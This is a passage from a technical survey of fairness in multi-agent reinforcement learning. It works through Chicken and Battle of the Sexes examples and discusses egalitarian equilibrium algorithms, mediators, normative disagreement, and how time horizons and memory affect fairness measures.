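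- An agent that hears "leave" does not know whether the other heard "leave" (weight a) or "stay" (weight b). Obeying is worth 6a + 2b and staying is worth 7a, so it obeys if a ≤ 2b.
- An agent that hears "stay" obeys if 7b ≥ 6b + 2c, which means b ≥ 2c.

Each agent's expected return is 6a + 9b. Since "both stay" adds nothing to it, the best plan has c = 0 and a = 1 − 2b. The return is then 6 − 3b, so b should be as small as possible. The condition a ≤ 2b requires b to be at least 1/4, so the best plan has b = 1/4 and a = 1/2. Half of the time, the mediator recommends that both agents leave, and each agent's expected return is 6 − 0.75 = 5.25.

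No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total, because mixing any such equilibrium equally with its mirror image produces a symmetric one with the same total. Each agent's instruction must be kept secret from the other, because an agent told to leave would stay and take 7 if it knew the other had been told the same.

### The threat of later rounds

Agents that meet repeatedly can make their behaviour depend on what happened before. Suppose both leave in every round until one of them stays. From then on the other agent stays in every round, and the deviator can do no better than leave and collect 2. With discount factor γ, keeping to the arrangement is worth 6/(1 − γ), and deviating is worth 7 once and 2 in each later round. The arrangement is stable if

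6/(1 − γ) ≥ 7 + 2γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 6 ≥ 7 − 5γ, so γ ≥ 0.2. The discount factor γ can represent patience or the probability of another round.

The threat is believable because the punishing agent earns 7 in every round of punishment. It is also the harshest threat possible, since an agent can guarantee itself 2 by always leaving. A milder punishment works only if the agents are more patient. If both agents return to the symmetric equilibrium after a deviation, the deviator gets 14/3 in later rounds and the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

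Repeating the game makes it possible for the agents to get 6 each, but doesn't make that outcome likely. Playing (7, 2) in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. More generally, the *folk theorem* for average returns holds that agents can sustain any achievable return vector that gives each of them more than its security value, the most it can guarantee itself. Some of these return vectors are very uneven, so someone still has to select a fair one.

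### FolkEgal

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm that finds a fair equilibrium for two agents. The agents play a Markov game over and over. Each round is one complete play of that game, and the agents care about their average return per round over an unlimited number of rounds. FolkEgal proceeds as follows:

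1. Solve two zero-sum games. In each, one agent maximises its return and the other tries to minimise it. This gives the agents' security values, which serve as the disagreement point, and an attack strategy with which each agent can hold the other to its security value.
2. Subtract the security values, so that returns become gains. The target is the *egalitarian point*, the outcome whose smaller gain is as large as possible. It usually lies on the egalitarian line, where both gains are equal.
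3. Find the joint policy that is best for agent 1 and the one that is best for agent 2, and call their outcomes R and L. Each is an ordinary single-agent problem, because one controller chooses all the actions. If agent 1 has the smaller gain even at R, then R is the egalitarian point and no search is necessary. The same applies to agent 2 at L.
4. Otherwise, find the weight w at which w × (agent 1's gain) + (1 − w) × (agent 2's gain) is the same for L and R. Solve the single-agent problem that maximises this weighted gain. If the solution scores higher than L and R, it replaces the one on its side of the egalitarian line, and this step repeats. If not, the egalitarian point is where the straight line from L to R crosses the egalitarian line.
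5. Alternate between the last two joint policies in the proportion that equalises the gains, and answer any deviation with the attack strategy. If the smaller gain at the egalitarian point is no larger than the error tolerance, both agents play defensively instead.

In Chicken, each agent's security value is 2, so the four cells become gains of (5, 0), (0, 5), (4, 4) and (−2, −2). The search starts with R = (5, 0) and L = (0, 5), which have equal weighted gains of 2.5 at w = 1/2. The best cell at that weight is (4, 4), with a weighted gain of 4, and it replaces R. The new pair has equal weighted gains of 4 at w = 1/5, and no cell does better at that weight, so the search stops. Since (4, 4) already lies on the egalitarian line, FolkEgal makes both agents leave in every round.

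Every repetition of step 4 at least halves the area in which a better outcome could still lie. Finding the egalitarian point to within ε takes at most log₂(2U²/ε²) repetitions, where U is the largest possible return. For returns of up to 100 and an accuracy of 0.01, this is 28 repetitions. The total running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

One-shot games are much harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player matrix game has a Nash equilibrium that guarantees each player a given return, so no polynomial-time method is known and most researchers expect none exists. Finding any equilibrium, fair or unfair, is already difficult. Albrecht and colleagues cover the result that even approximating one is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time method. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues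 (2025) note in *Convex Markov Games* that the Markov game version is at least as hard.

The difference arises because the policies in a one-shot equilibrium must be best responses to each other simultaneously. In a repeated game, threats give the agents a reason to keep to a joint policy, so the remaining problem is to choose a good one, as if a single agent controlled everything. Correlated equilibria of matrix games are also easy to optimise over, because their conditions are linear in the probabilities, as in the derivation of 5.25.

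Munoz de Cote and Littman used five small grid games to compare FolkEgal with CE-VI, a method that computes a correlated equilibrium in each state. Agents received a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each move, or 10 in the last game.

| Grid game | CE-VI | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
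| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the grid version of Chicken, both agents prefer a central path. CE-VI sends one agent along it and the other through a slower side passage. Under FolkEgal, one agent takes the central path and waits beside the goal until the other catches up, and they swap roles between rounds. Compared with CE-VI, this lowers the favoured agent's return by 4.7 and raises the other's by 39.9. In the asymmetric game, the returns are equal only on average. In about one round in ten, agent 2 makes way and gets −10 while agent 1 gets 85. In the other rounds, agent 1 gets 32.1 and agent 2 gets 42.1.

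FolkEgal needs a full description of the game in advance and handles only two agents. Its definition of equal gains also assumes that the agents' units are comparable. Its threat of punishment may fail to deter deviation, because the other agent may not carry it out. A Nash equilibrium requires only that an agent would not gain by deviating if the threat were carried out, and the attack strategy may hurt the attacker as well. Over an unlimited number of rounds, a short punishment has no effect on average reward, but agents that discount the future do lose by punishing, so they may prefer to forgive.

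### Learning the egalitarian solution from experience

*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) removes the need to know the rewards in advance. Two agents repeatedly play a matrix game with random rewards, and neither knows the average rewards at the start. After every round, each agent sees both agents' actions and rewards.

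Their example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, which is the one-shot equilibrium. If only agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0.1 and agent 2 gets 1.8. If only agent 1 defects, it gets 1.8 and agent 2 gets 0. The total is highest when only agent 2 defects, but agent 1 then gets less than the 0.3 it could guarantee itself. If the agents take turns defecting, in almost equal proportions, each averages just over 0.92, which is more than they get by always cooperating.

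Tossou and colleagues prove that the egalitarian solution never needs more than two joint actions, so an algorithm can find it by checking every pair. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each average reward and assumes the highest value in each range. It plays the egalitarian solution of this optimistic game until the agents have doubled the number of times they have played some joint action, then recalculates. It departs from that solution when it needs more data, for example because a security value is still too uncertain.

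They measure success by *regret*. Each agent's shortfall is the total reward the egalitarian solution would have given it over T rounds minus the total it received, and regret is the larger of the two shortfalls. When both agents use the algorithm, regret is at most of order (ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) with high probability. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than T^(2/3), so only the logarithmic factor could be improved.

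For a single learner, the usual order is √T. Ignoring logarithms, halving the average shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds at √T and eight times as many at T^(2/3). The order rises to T^(2/3) because a tiny change in the rewards can move the egalitarian solution a long way. For example, two nearly identical games may have egalitarian values of (0.5, 1) and (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε). The lower return is only ε higher in the second game, but the other agent's return is nearly half what it was in the first. To tell the games apart, the agents must try the joint actions about 1/ε² times. With ε = T^(−1/3), that takes T^(2/3) rounds.

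The guarantee is also weak over short periods. For a game with two actions per agent, the main term of the bound is 12 × (4 ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 per round rules nothing out. This term drops below 1 per round only after about 78,000 rounds. Learning may be much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

The agent must also know whether its opponent is running the same algorithm. Against any other opponent, it aims only for its security value, and Tossou and colleagues obtain regret of about √T relative to that value. They leave open whether similar results hold for Markov games or for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

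### Choosing among equilibria when a resource is limited

Threats are unnecessary if fair outcomes are already among the equilibria, which is common when agents share a limited resource. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its own decision within the limits that the others' decisions leave it. Hall and colleagues point out that games with shared resources typically have infinitely many of these equilibria, so whoever runs the system has to choose one.

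In their example, two electric cars share one unit of charge. Each car's cost combines a penalty for falling short of its target with an electricity price that rises with total demand. Once the cars use up the supply, neither can take more. A car gains by taking less only if it has more than 0.818 units, because its last bit of charge then costs more than it is worth. Every division of the supply from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182) is therefore an equilibrium.

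The standard choice is the *variational equilibrium*, in which all agents face the same shadow price. The shadow price is how much an agent's cost would fall, per unit, if it could have slightly more of the resource. In this example it is proportional to 0.818 − uᵢ, where uᵢ is car i's charge, so two identical cars get 0.5 each. If car 1's cost triples, so does its shadow price, and the condition becomes

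3(0.818 − u₁) = 0.818 − u₂, with u₁ + u₂ = 1.

This gives 4u₁ = 2.636, so the division moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.659, 0.341). The set of equilibria stays the same, as it does whenever only the scale of an agent's costs changes. Checking stability therefore doesn't require comparing one car's costs with the other's, but the standard way of selecting an equilibrium assumes that their cost units are comparable. Engineers often defend that selection as fair because everyone faces the same price. Hall and colleagues reply that an equal price means little if the agents' costs are on different scales.

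One proposal is to choose a fairness criterion openly and optimise it over the set of equilibria. For two cars, this means searching along a line. For games with several shared limits, there is a method that handles quadratic costs and linear constraints, but the general case remains open.

Restricting the choice to equilibria can rule out the division the criterion would otherwise favour. Hall and colleagues also simulated cars that needed 1.2 and 0.8 units, and varied the supply. Once the supply passed about 1.3, maximin could no longer equalise the cars' costs, because the equal-cost division was no longer an equilibrium. At about 1.54, the supply limit stopped constraining the cars, and only one equilibrium was left. An operator who then wanted a different division would have to change the agents' incentives.

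### Preferences about long-run behaviour

One way to change incentives is to make fairness part of what each agent maximises. An ordinary reward depends on the current state and actions, so it cannot encode a preference for two events to happen equally often. Gemp and colleagues extend Markov games to *convex Markov games*, in which an agent's utility can depend on its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. The utility must be concave in that measure, a condition that ordinary returns satisfy. Gemp and colleagues prove that such games always have a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises between whole policies.

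Gemp and colleagues tested fairness in a repeated Battle of the Sexes about concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. Meeting at a concert gives a reward of 3 to the agent that prefers it and 2 to the other, and missing each other gives both nothing. Both agents also lose the square of the difference between how often they meet at Bach and how often they meet at Stravinsky. The researchers used gradient descent to find an equilibrium by reducing an upper bound on *exploitability*, the most any agent could gain by switching policy.

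In all ten trials, each agent voted for its favourite concert 60% of the time, whatever had happened the day before. Exploitability was at most 0.000025, and the difference in attendance was just as small. Gemp and colleagues call this fair by their metric, but the returns are poor. The agents meet at each concert with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so each earns 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2 per day. Taking turns would earn each an average of 2.5, with almost no difference in attendance. If they always met at the same concert, even the agent that preferred the other one would earn 2.

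The learned policies are the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game. An agent is indifferent between the concerts when the other agent chooses the first agent's favourite with probability q, where 3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 0.4. The penalty ruled out always meeting at the same concert. The agents could have taken turns, since their policies could depend on the previous day's choices, but the method did not favour this over missing each other about half the time.

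### Mediators that choose leaders

An outside party can influence the outcome by changing the order of play as well as the agents' rewards. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers games in which one agent leads at each step and the others respond. Leading is an advantage, and a mediator learns to choose the leader. In the experiments, the mediator is trained to maximise the lowest return any agent receives.

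The version of Chicken in these experiments has the payoffs used above. If the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and its follower gets 2. If it swerves, it gets 2 and its follower gets 7. If it brakes, both get 6. Each episode lasts four steps. If one selfish agent always led and went straight, it would get 28 and the other agent 8. If two selfish agents took turns leading, each would get 18. If the leader braked at every step, each would get 24.

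The mediator bases its choice partly on how much each agent has already earned. An agent that goes straight moves ahead in earnings and loses its chance to lead in the next step, so braking becomes the selfish choice. This works like the threat in repeated Chicken, except that the mediator carries out the punishment instead of the agents.

The incentive to brake disappears in the last step, when an agent has no later leadership to lose. In a test with a simple mediator that gave the lead to whichever agent had earned less, the agent learned to brake in the first three steps and go straight in the fourth, which gives returns of 25 and 20. Adding a final stage in which the mediator threatens to transfer reward from one agent to another restores the incentive. In Chicken, any transfer above 1 makes going straight worse than braking, and with the threat in place the agent learned to brake in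 all four steps.

With all of these incentives, the method reached the highest possible minimum return in two-agent and four-agent Chicken, and came close in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It did better there than fixed, alternating or elected leaders. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree.

A proof of convergence to an optimally fair joint policy covers a narrower case, in which everyone knows the game, leading always improves an agent's expected return, and in each state exactly one action gives a leader its best chance of leading again. Throughout the work, followers respond to the leader short-sightedly and predictably. The agents must also accept a mediator that can take reward away from them, and an operator with that power could correct an unfair division directly.

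### Agents with different ideas of fairness

So far the agents have been selfish and the designer has chosen the fairness criterion. If different organisations train their agents separately, each may choose its own reasonable criterion. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that such agents can fail to cooperate even though they all aim at a fair result.

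Suppose two agents choose between concerts B and S. Meeting at B gives them rewards of (4, 1), meeting at S gives (2, 2), and missing each other gives both nothing. Maximising the sum of rewards selects B, with 5 against 4, while maximin selects S. Maximising the product of expected rewards selects a fair coin flip between the concerts, which gives (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If agent 1 follows the sum and agent 2 follows maximin, they go to different concerts and get nothing. This problem is less serious in a symmetric game, where a fair coin is acceptable under all of these criteria.

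Stastny and colleagues compared *self-play*, which tests agents with the partners they trained with, with *cross-play*, which pairs agents that trained separately. One of their two learning methods, amTFT, trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy to use when the other agent seems to defect. The welfare function was either the sum of returns or an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for gaps between the agents' accumulated rewards.

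Agents that trained separately generally still cooperated in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. They did much worse in two games with several, the repeated concert game and a game in which two players move around a grid with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a cooperation coin only together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the same colour can collect a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the players' total reward, but a more equal result requires letting the less favoured player take a disagreement coin now and then.

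The table shows cross-play scores in this second game. A score of 1 means the outcome is optimal under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means it is no better than a failure to cooperate. Rows show the criterion used by the player in one role, and columns show the criterion used by the player in the other.

| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
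| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score falls to 0.12 when a player that maximises the sum meets an inequity-averse one, but it is 0.92 with the roles reversed. A likely reason is that only the first pairing triggers punishment. An inequity-averse player in the less favoured role sometimes takes a disagreement coin, which a partner that maximises the sum treats as defection, whereas a player that maximises the sum leaves those coins alone in that role. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing behaviour that served an impartial welfare function.

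Their remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which accepts more than one criterion. The "Either" agents in the table start with one welfare function from a list. If the other agent's behaviour fits a different function on the list, they choose again from the list at random. They punish only behaviour that fits no function on the list. Making one player adaptive raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player adapts. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

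Accepting either criterion puts an agent at a disadvantage, because it will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each owner therefore has a reason to make its agent accept only the criterion that suits it best, and if both do, the original failure returns.

Yet an agent gains nothing by insisting on its own criterion if the other agent insists too. Suppose each agent plays its part in the joint policy that is best under its own criterion, and both of these joint policies are equilibria. Agent 1 then gets no more than it would if both agents followed agent 2's criterion, since otherwise it could gain by deviating from that equilibrium. The same holds for agent 2 with the roles reversed. In the concert game, this means agent 1 can get at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1, and in fact both get 0. Either agent would have done better to give in, but, as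 in Chicken, each prefers that the other does.

The remedy also relies on strong assumptions. Agents must know each other's reward functions to tell whether another agent is defecting or applying a different criterion, and the agents' owners may have reasons to misstate those functions. People have to write the list of welfare functions and the rule for switching between them in advance. A shared list would not help agents that disagree about the facts, such as how likely a shortage is, because they could apply the same criterion and still choose incompatible policies.

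## Fixing the time span: fairness in changing environments

Agents' total rewards can be equal over a year but unequal in every week of it. Before applying a fairness criterion, an evaluator has to decide how long a period to total rewards over, and whether to compare the rewards agents can expect or the rewards they actually receive. Either choice can change whether the same joint policy counts as fair.

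### Taking turns

Suppose the agents in the Battle of the Sexes alternate between the two meetings and start at A, which agent 1 prefers. Agent 1 receives 10, 7, 10, 7 and so on, while agent 2 receives 7, 10, 7, 10. Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ *normalises* it, which puts it on the scale of a single round. The normalised returns are

U₁ = (10 + 7γ)/(1 + γ) and U₂ = (7 + 10γ)/(1 + γ).

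At γ = 0.9 they are about 8.58 and 8.42, and at γ = 0.5 they are 9 and 8. The gap is 3(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

This gap matters if an early reward really is worth more than a later one, for example because a vaccine that arrives sooner prevents more illness. But designers often choose γ to keep training stable, and a gap that comes only from that choice harms nobody. The evaluator should use a discount factor that reflects how much delay harms the agents, even if training used a different one.

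Longer turns widen the gap. If each turn lasts k rounds, γᵏ replaces γ in the formulas. At γ = 0.99, turns of one round give 8.51 and 8.49, but turns of 100 rounds give 9.20 and 7.80.

The running totals show the same problem without discounting. After the first turn of 100 rounds, agent 1 has 1,000 and agent 2 has 700. The totals are equal at round 200 and then separate again, so agent 1 is ahead after 199 of every 200 rounds. With turns of one round, agent 1 is ahead half the time, but never by more than 3.

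Repeating the order A, B, B, A stops the same agent from always being ahead. It also cuts the gap in normalised returns to 3(1 − γ)²/(1 + γ²), which at γ = 0.9 is about 0.02 instead of 0.16. But an agent now waits two rounds for its preferred meeting, then gets it twice in a row. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) treats regular waiting times as a separate part of fairness. In its example, self-driving vehicles share a single-lane bridge. Even if every vehicle crosses equally often, one that holds the bridge for long stretches makes the others wait too long.

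*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment to show that equal totals reveal little about timing. Two to ten agents race for one prize in each episode. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several but not all arrive together, each earns a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody earns anything. The ideal is *perfect alternation*, in which each of n agents wins exactly once in any n consecutive episodes. The main score, CALT, is 1 for perfect alternation and falls when the same agents keep arriving or when agents tie.

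The agents used Q-learning, which builds a table of the expected return from each action in each state. With five agents, the lowest total reward was 96% of the highest, yet CALT was only 0.062, compared with 0.243 for agents that moved at random. The shortfall is partly due to ties, which waste the prize, as well as poor rotation. The learners were also simple, and Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether stronger methods would do better. The random agents also had nearly equal numbers of wins, so near-equality over a long run is weak evidence that agents are taking turns.

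### Equal chances or equal results

Now suppose the agents toss a fair coin once to choose a meeting place and always meet there afterwards. Each agent's expected return is 8.5, but one agent will actually get 10 and the other 7. The arrangement is fair *ex ante* (before the toss) but unfair *ex post* (after it).

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which one allocation is envy-free in expectation but has less than a 1% chance of leaving nobody envious. Another allocation of the same items has a 99% chance of leaving nobody envious, even though it is not envy-free in expectation.

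In formulas, the difference is whether one averages before or after applying the welfare function W. Ex ante welfare is W(E[G]), where G is the vector of returns in a single run. Averaging ex post welfare gives E[W(G)]. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third option, which is to apply W to the rewards at every step and then add up the results. All of these agree if W is a weighted sum. They can disagree if W is a product or a minimum, as the Battle of the Sexes shows over 100 rounds (with returns as undiscounted averages per round):

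| Joint policy | Product of expected returns | Expected product for a whole run | Average product in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One toss decides for good | 72.25 | 70 | 70 |
| New toss every round | 72.25 | 72.23 | 70 |
| Taking turns | 72.25 | 72.25 | 70 |

The difference between the first two columns of numbers is the covariance of the agents' returns, which measures how far the returns move together. It is negative here because one agent's good luck is the other's bad luck. With a single toss it is −2.25, and with a new toss in each of T rounds it shrinks to −2.25/T. But the typical gap between the agents' totals grows as 3√T, from about 30 after 100 rounds to about 300 after 10,000, even as the gap per round falls from 0.3 to 0.03.

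The argument for calculating welfare in each run before averaging is that people experience the outcome of a run, not the average over runs. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability with one that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The random policy has the higher Nash welfare if returns are averaged first, but in every run one user gets nothing, so Nash welfare is zero. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare so that a policy like this does not count as fair.

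In the table, however, expected Nash welfare is no higher for tossing a coin than for always favouring agent 1, although most people would think it fairer to give both agents a chance. If a prize is indivisible and available only once, an equal chance is the most anyone can offer. Expected Nash welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues prove that getting arbitrarily close to the best value is computationally intractable even in a small environment without randomness, whereas an efficient method exists for the Nash welfare of expected returns.

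A common rule of thumb is to choose when to average based on how often the policy will run. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), averaging first is correct if the average over many executions matters, and averaging last is correct if a single execution matters. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day with a patient who is treated once. For fairness, many executions help only if the same agents take part in all of them. A hospital may run its policy thousands of times, but one patient's good luck does not make up for another's bad luck.

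A stricter ex post standard requires every possible outcome to be acceptable, not just the average one. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that giving each arriving item to a random person is exactly envy-free ex ante. But randomness doesn't help meet the ex post standard when the items are fixed in advance, because a method without randomness can guarantee any level of fairness that a randomised method guarantees in every outcome.

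In the Battle of the Sexes, the agents can achieve both kinds of fairness by tossing a coin to decide who goes first and then taking turns. This makes their expected returns equal at any discount factor and keeps their totals within 3 of each other.

### Deciding when to check

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the delivery of 80,000 vaccines to show why timing matters. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. Another sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 vaccines, but under the first, country B receives none for the first two months.

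Their definitions start from a status function U(τ), which lists how well each party has done after the history τ, for instance its total reward so far. A welfare function W turns that list into a score. The definitions differ in when one calculates the score:

| Notion | When one checks | Battle of the Sexes with turns of 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term fairness | Only at the end | Equal if the game ends after a multiple of 200 rounds |
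| Periodic fairness | Every p rounds | Always equal for p = 200; a gap of 300 at every other check for p = 100 |
| Anytime fairness | After every round | Unequal at 199 checks out of 200 |
| Bounded fairness | Whenever a chosen condition holds | Always equal if one checks after both agents have had a full turn |

Bounded fairness suits processes with natural milestones, such as each million vaccines delivered. But it also lets an evaluator pick moments when the process looks fair, so the condition for when to measure fairness needs to be set in advance.

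Every kind of fairness except long-term fairness also requires combining the scores from several checks. Alamdari and colleagues mention the average, a discounted sum and the lowest score. All of these lose the information about which agent was behind. Over four rounds, the orders A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A both produce gaps of 3, 0, 3 and 0, so they score the same, even though agent 1 leads both times in the first order and each agent leads once in the second. To tell them apart, one can add up each agent's signed distance from the agents' mean over the four rounds before combining the results across agents. For agent 1, this gives 1.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 in the first order and 1.5 + 0 − 1.5 + 0 = 0 in the second.

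Frequent fairness checks are also sometimes impossible to pass. When items are indivisible, researchers often settle for *envy-freeness up to one good*, which means that nobody would envy another person's share if one item were removed from it. A planner can always achieve this at the end. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) reports that with two agents the planner can also maintain it after every arrival, but with three or more this may be impossible, even if the planner knows the whole sequence in advance. The standard model requires the planner to hand out each item as soon as it arrives, and *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) examines how much of the difficulty comes from that rule. Papadopoulos and colleagues recount that if every day brings the same items, the planner can restore the guarantee by holding items back for up to n/2 rounds.

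A single time span may not be enough. Mertens and colleagues imagine three employees who divide three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units a day and at around 400 units a month. The most toxic task exposes the most skilled employee to an average of 17.5 units a day, and the others to 28 and 56. If the most skilled employee always does this task, each day's dose stays fairly low, but the total over 30 days is 525 units. To keep that total below 400, someone else has to do the task on about nine days, with a daily dose averaging more than 25 units, even if the most skilled employee does the least toxic task on those days. A schedule based only on daily or only on monthly exposure would miss this conflict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods should be able to optimise for several timescales at once.

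### Why a fair policy needs memory

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the *Markov property*, which means that the future depends only on the current state and action. Fairness over time breaks this property because the fair choice also depends on what happened in earlier rounds. The Battle of the Sexes has one state, yet the fair next meeting is at B if the totals are 10 and 7, and at A if they are 7 and 10. Agents whose policies depend only on the state can toss a new coin in every round, but they cannot take turns.

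A policy without memory can do much worse than one with memory. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, receives 1 unit. The policy then chooses one user to leave out and gives every other user 1 unit. A policy with memory leaves out the user who already has a unit, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A policy without memory picks that user with probability 1/n, and any other choice leaves someone with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0. With ten users, its expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

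The remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. In the Battle of the Sexes, the agents need to track only m, the number of meetings at A minus the number at B. They go to A when m is 0 and to B when m is 1, so each choice again depends only on the state. For a general welfare function, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* adds the whole vector of accumulated rewards to the state and proves that maximising an ordinary return in the enlarged problem maximises welfare in the original one. Without the added history, the usual method of computing values one step at a time fails, because the welfare of the total rewards is not the sum of the welfare of each step's rewards.

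The threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games also rely on memory. *History Matters* (2026) gives a two-period example of reciprocity that policies based on the state alone cannot express. In practice, each agent has to know the others' totals, which partial observability may prevent.

Alamdari and colleagues prove when a finite memory is enough. The status function must have finitely many possible values, and a finite-state machine must be able to compute the current value from the history. A total over a run of fixed length meets both conditions, although it may need a large memory, but a running total with no upper limit does not.

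A large memory slows learning because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of state and memory. To address this, the FairQCM algorithm reuses each experience. Suppose a server gives a doughnut to one of five customers. The number of doughnuts each customer has already had doesn't affect what happens at the counter, so the algorithm can calculate what the result and the fairness score would have been if each customer had already received one or two more. It learns from these imagined cases as well as the real one.

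In the simulation, each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8 at every step, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer is wasted. Over episodes of 100 steps, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including one that stored the same totals without generating hypothetical cases. A network that learned what to remember beat some of the hand-designed memories and was quicker to avoid waste. FairQCM also performed best in a lending simulation, where fairness meant giving two groups equal numbers of loans and every method reached the required profit of 10%. These comparisons used at most five people and 100 steps, so they don't show how well exact memory works over much longer periods.

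### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory in which old rewards gradually lose weight. If uᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, the memory is

Zᵢ(t) = γₚ Zᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t), with 0 ≤ γₚ ≤ 1.

Setting γₚ to 0 considers only the current step, and setting it to 1 keeps the full total. In between, a reward from k steps ago has weight γₚᵏ. If no reward is negative or exceeds u_max, then

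Zᵢ(t) ≤ u_max (1 + γₚ + γₚ² + …) = u_max / (1 − γₚ),

however long the process runs. With rewards of up to 1 and a resolution of 0.1, the full total over 10,000 steps has about 100,000 possible levels for each agent. At γₚ = 0.99 the memory has 1,000. The weight of a reward halves after about 7 steps at γₚ = 0.9 and after about 69 steps at γₚ = 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten agents and two items to allocate at each step. Two advantaged agents valued an item between 0.8 and 1, and the other eight valued it between 0 and 1. A central allocator trained with PPO for a million steps and was rewarded mainly for improving welfare, calculated from the remembered amounts. Episodes lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps, and each setting had ten runs.

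An allocator without memory kept giving both items to the advantaged pair. An allocator that remembered full totals learned to be fair when episodes lasted up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the one without memory. Allocators with fading memory could still keep inequality low at 10,000 steps. Nash welfare needed only γₚ = 0.9, while maximin needed about 0.99 because the lowest total changes only when the worst-off agent receives something. The Gini coefficients were computed from undiscounted totals, so fading memory led to more equal lifetime results than exact memory did.

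This finding is about learning speed and doesn't show which memory is better in principle. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that in some cases the weaker methods seemed to be catching up near the end of training. They did not test exact memories that store only each agent's lead over the worst-off agent, which Alamdari and colleagues had tried. Those leads stay small under a fair policy and contain all the information needed for maximin.

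The main objection to a fading memory is that it erases old injustice. Suppose the pair in the Battle of the Sexes has met at A for 100 rounds, so that agent 1 is 300 ahead. At γₚ = 0.9 the remembered gap is 30. If the agents now always choose the place that raises the lower remembered amount, they go to B seven times in a row and then alternate, so agent 2 recovers 21 of the 300. At γₚ = 0.99 it recovers about 147. An agent that expects this has a reason to take as much as it can early and wait for the record to fade.

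Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting with psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. This evidence doesn't show that discounting is fair, especially when those who forgive aren't those who lost out. Kumar and Yeoh also consider full recall especially relevant to long-term funding of healthcare and education, where past disparities matter. A designer who needs discounting for training could keep a separate, exact record of large disparities and schedule when to correct them.

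### When the environment itself changes

So far the agents, rewards and rules have stayed the same. In most applications some of them change, and comparisons that were valid at the start stop being valid.

When agents arrive at different times, their lifetime totals are not comparable. In an example by Kumar and Yeoh, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If Alice has collected 1 unit per step, equalising totals means giving Bob everything for the next ten steps, although Alice took nothing from him. If past rewards are discounted by a factor of γₚ = 0.9 per step, Bob gets everything for five steps. Comparing only what each has received since Bob arrived would give him no priority. That seems right if Alice used what would otherwise have gone to waste, but not if she used up something Bob now needs. *Single-or-Sample* (2026) describes another approach for when group sizes are uncertain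 in advance, where members of each group get the same probability of receiving the resource.

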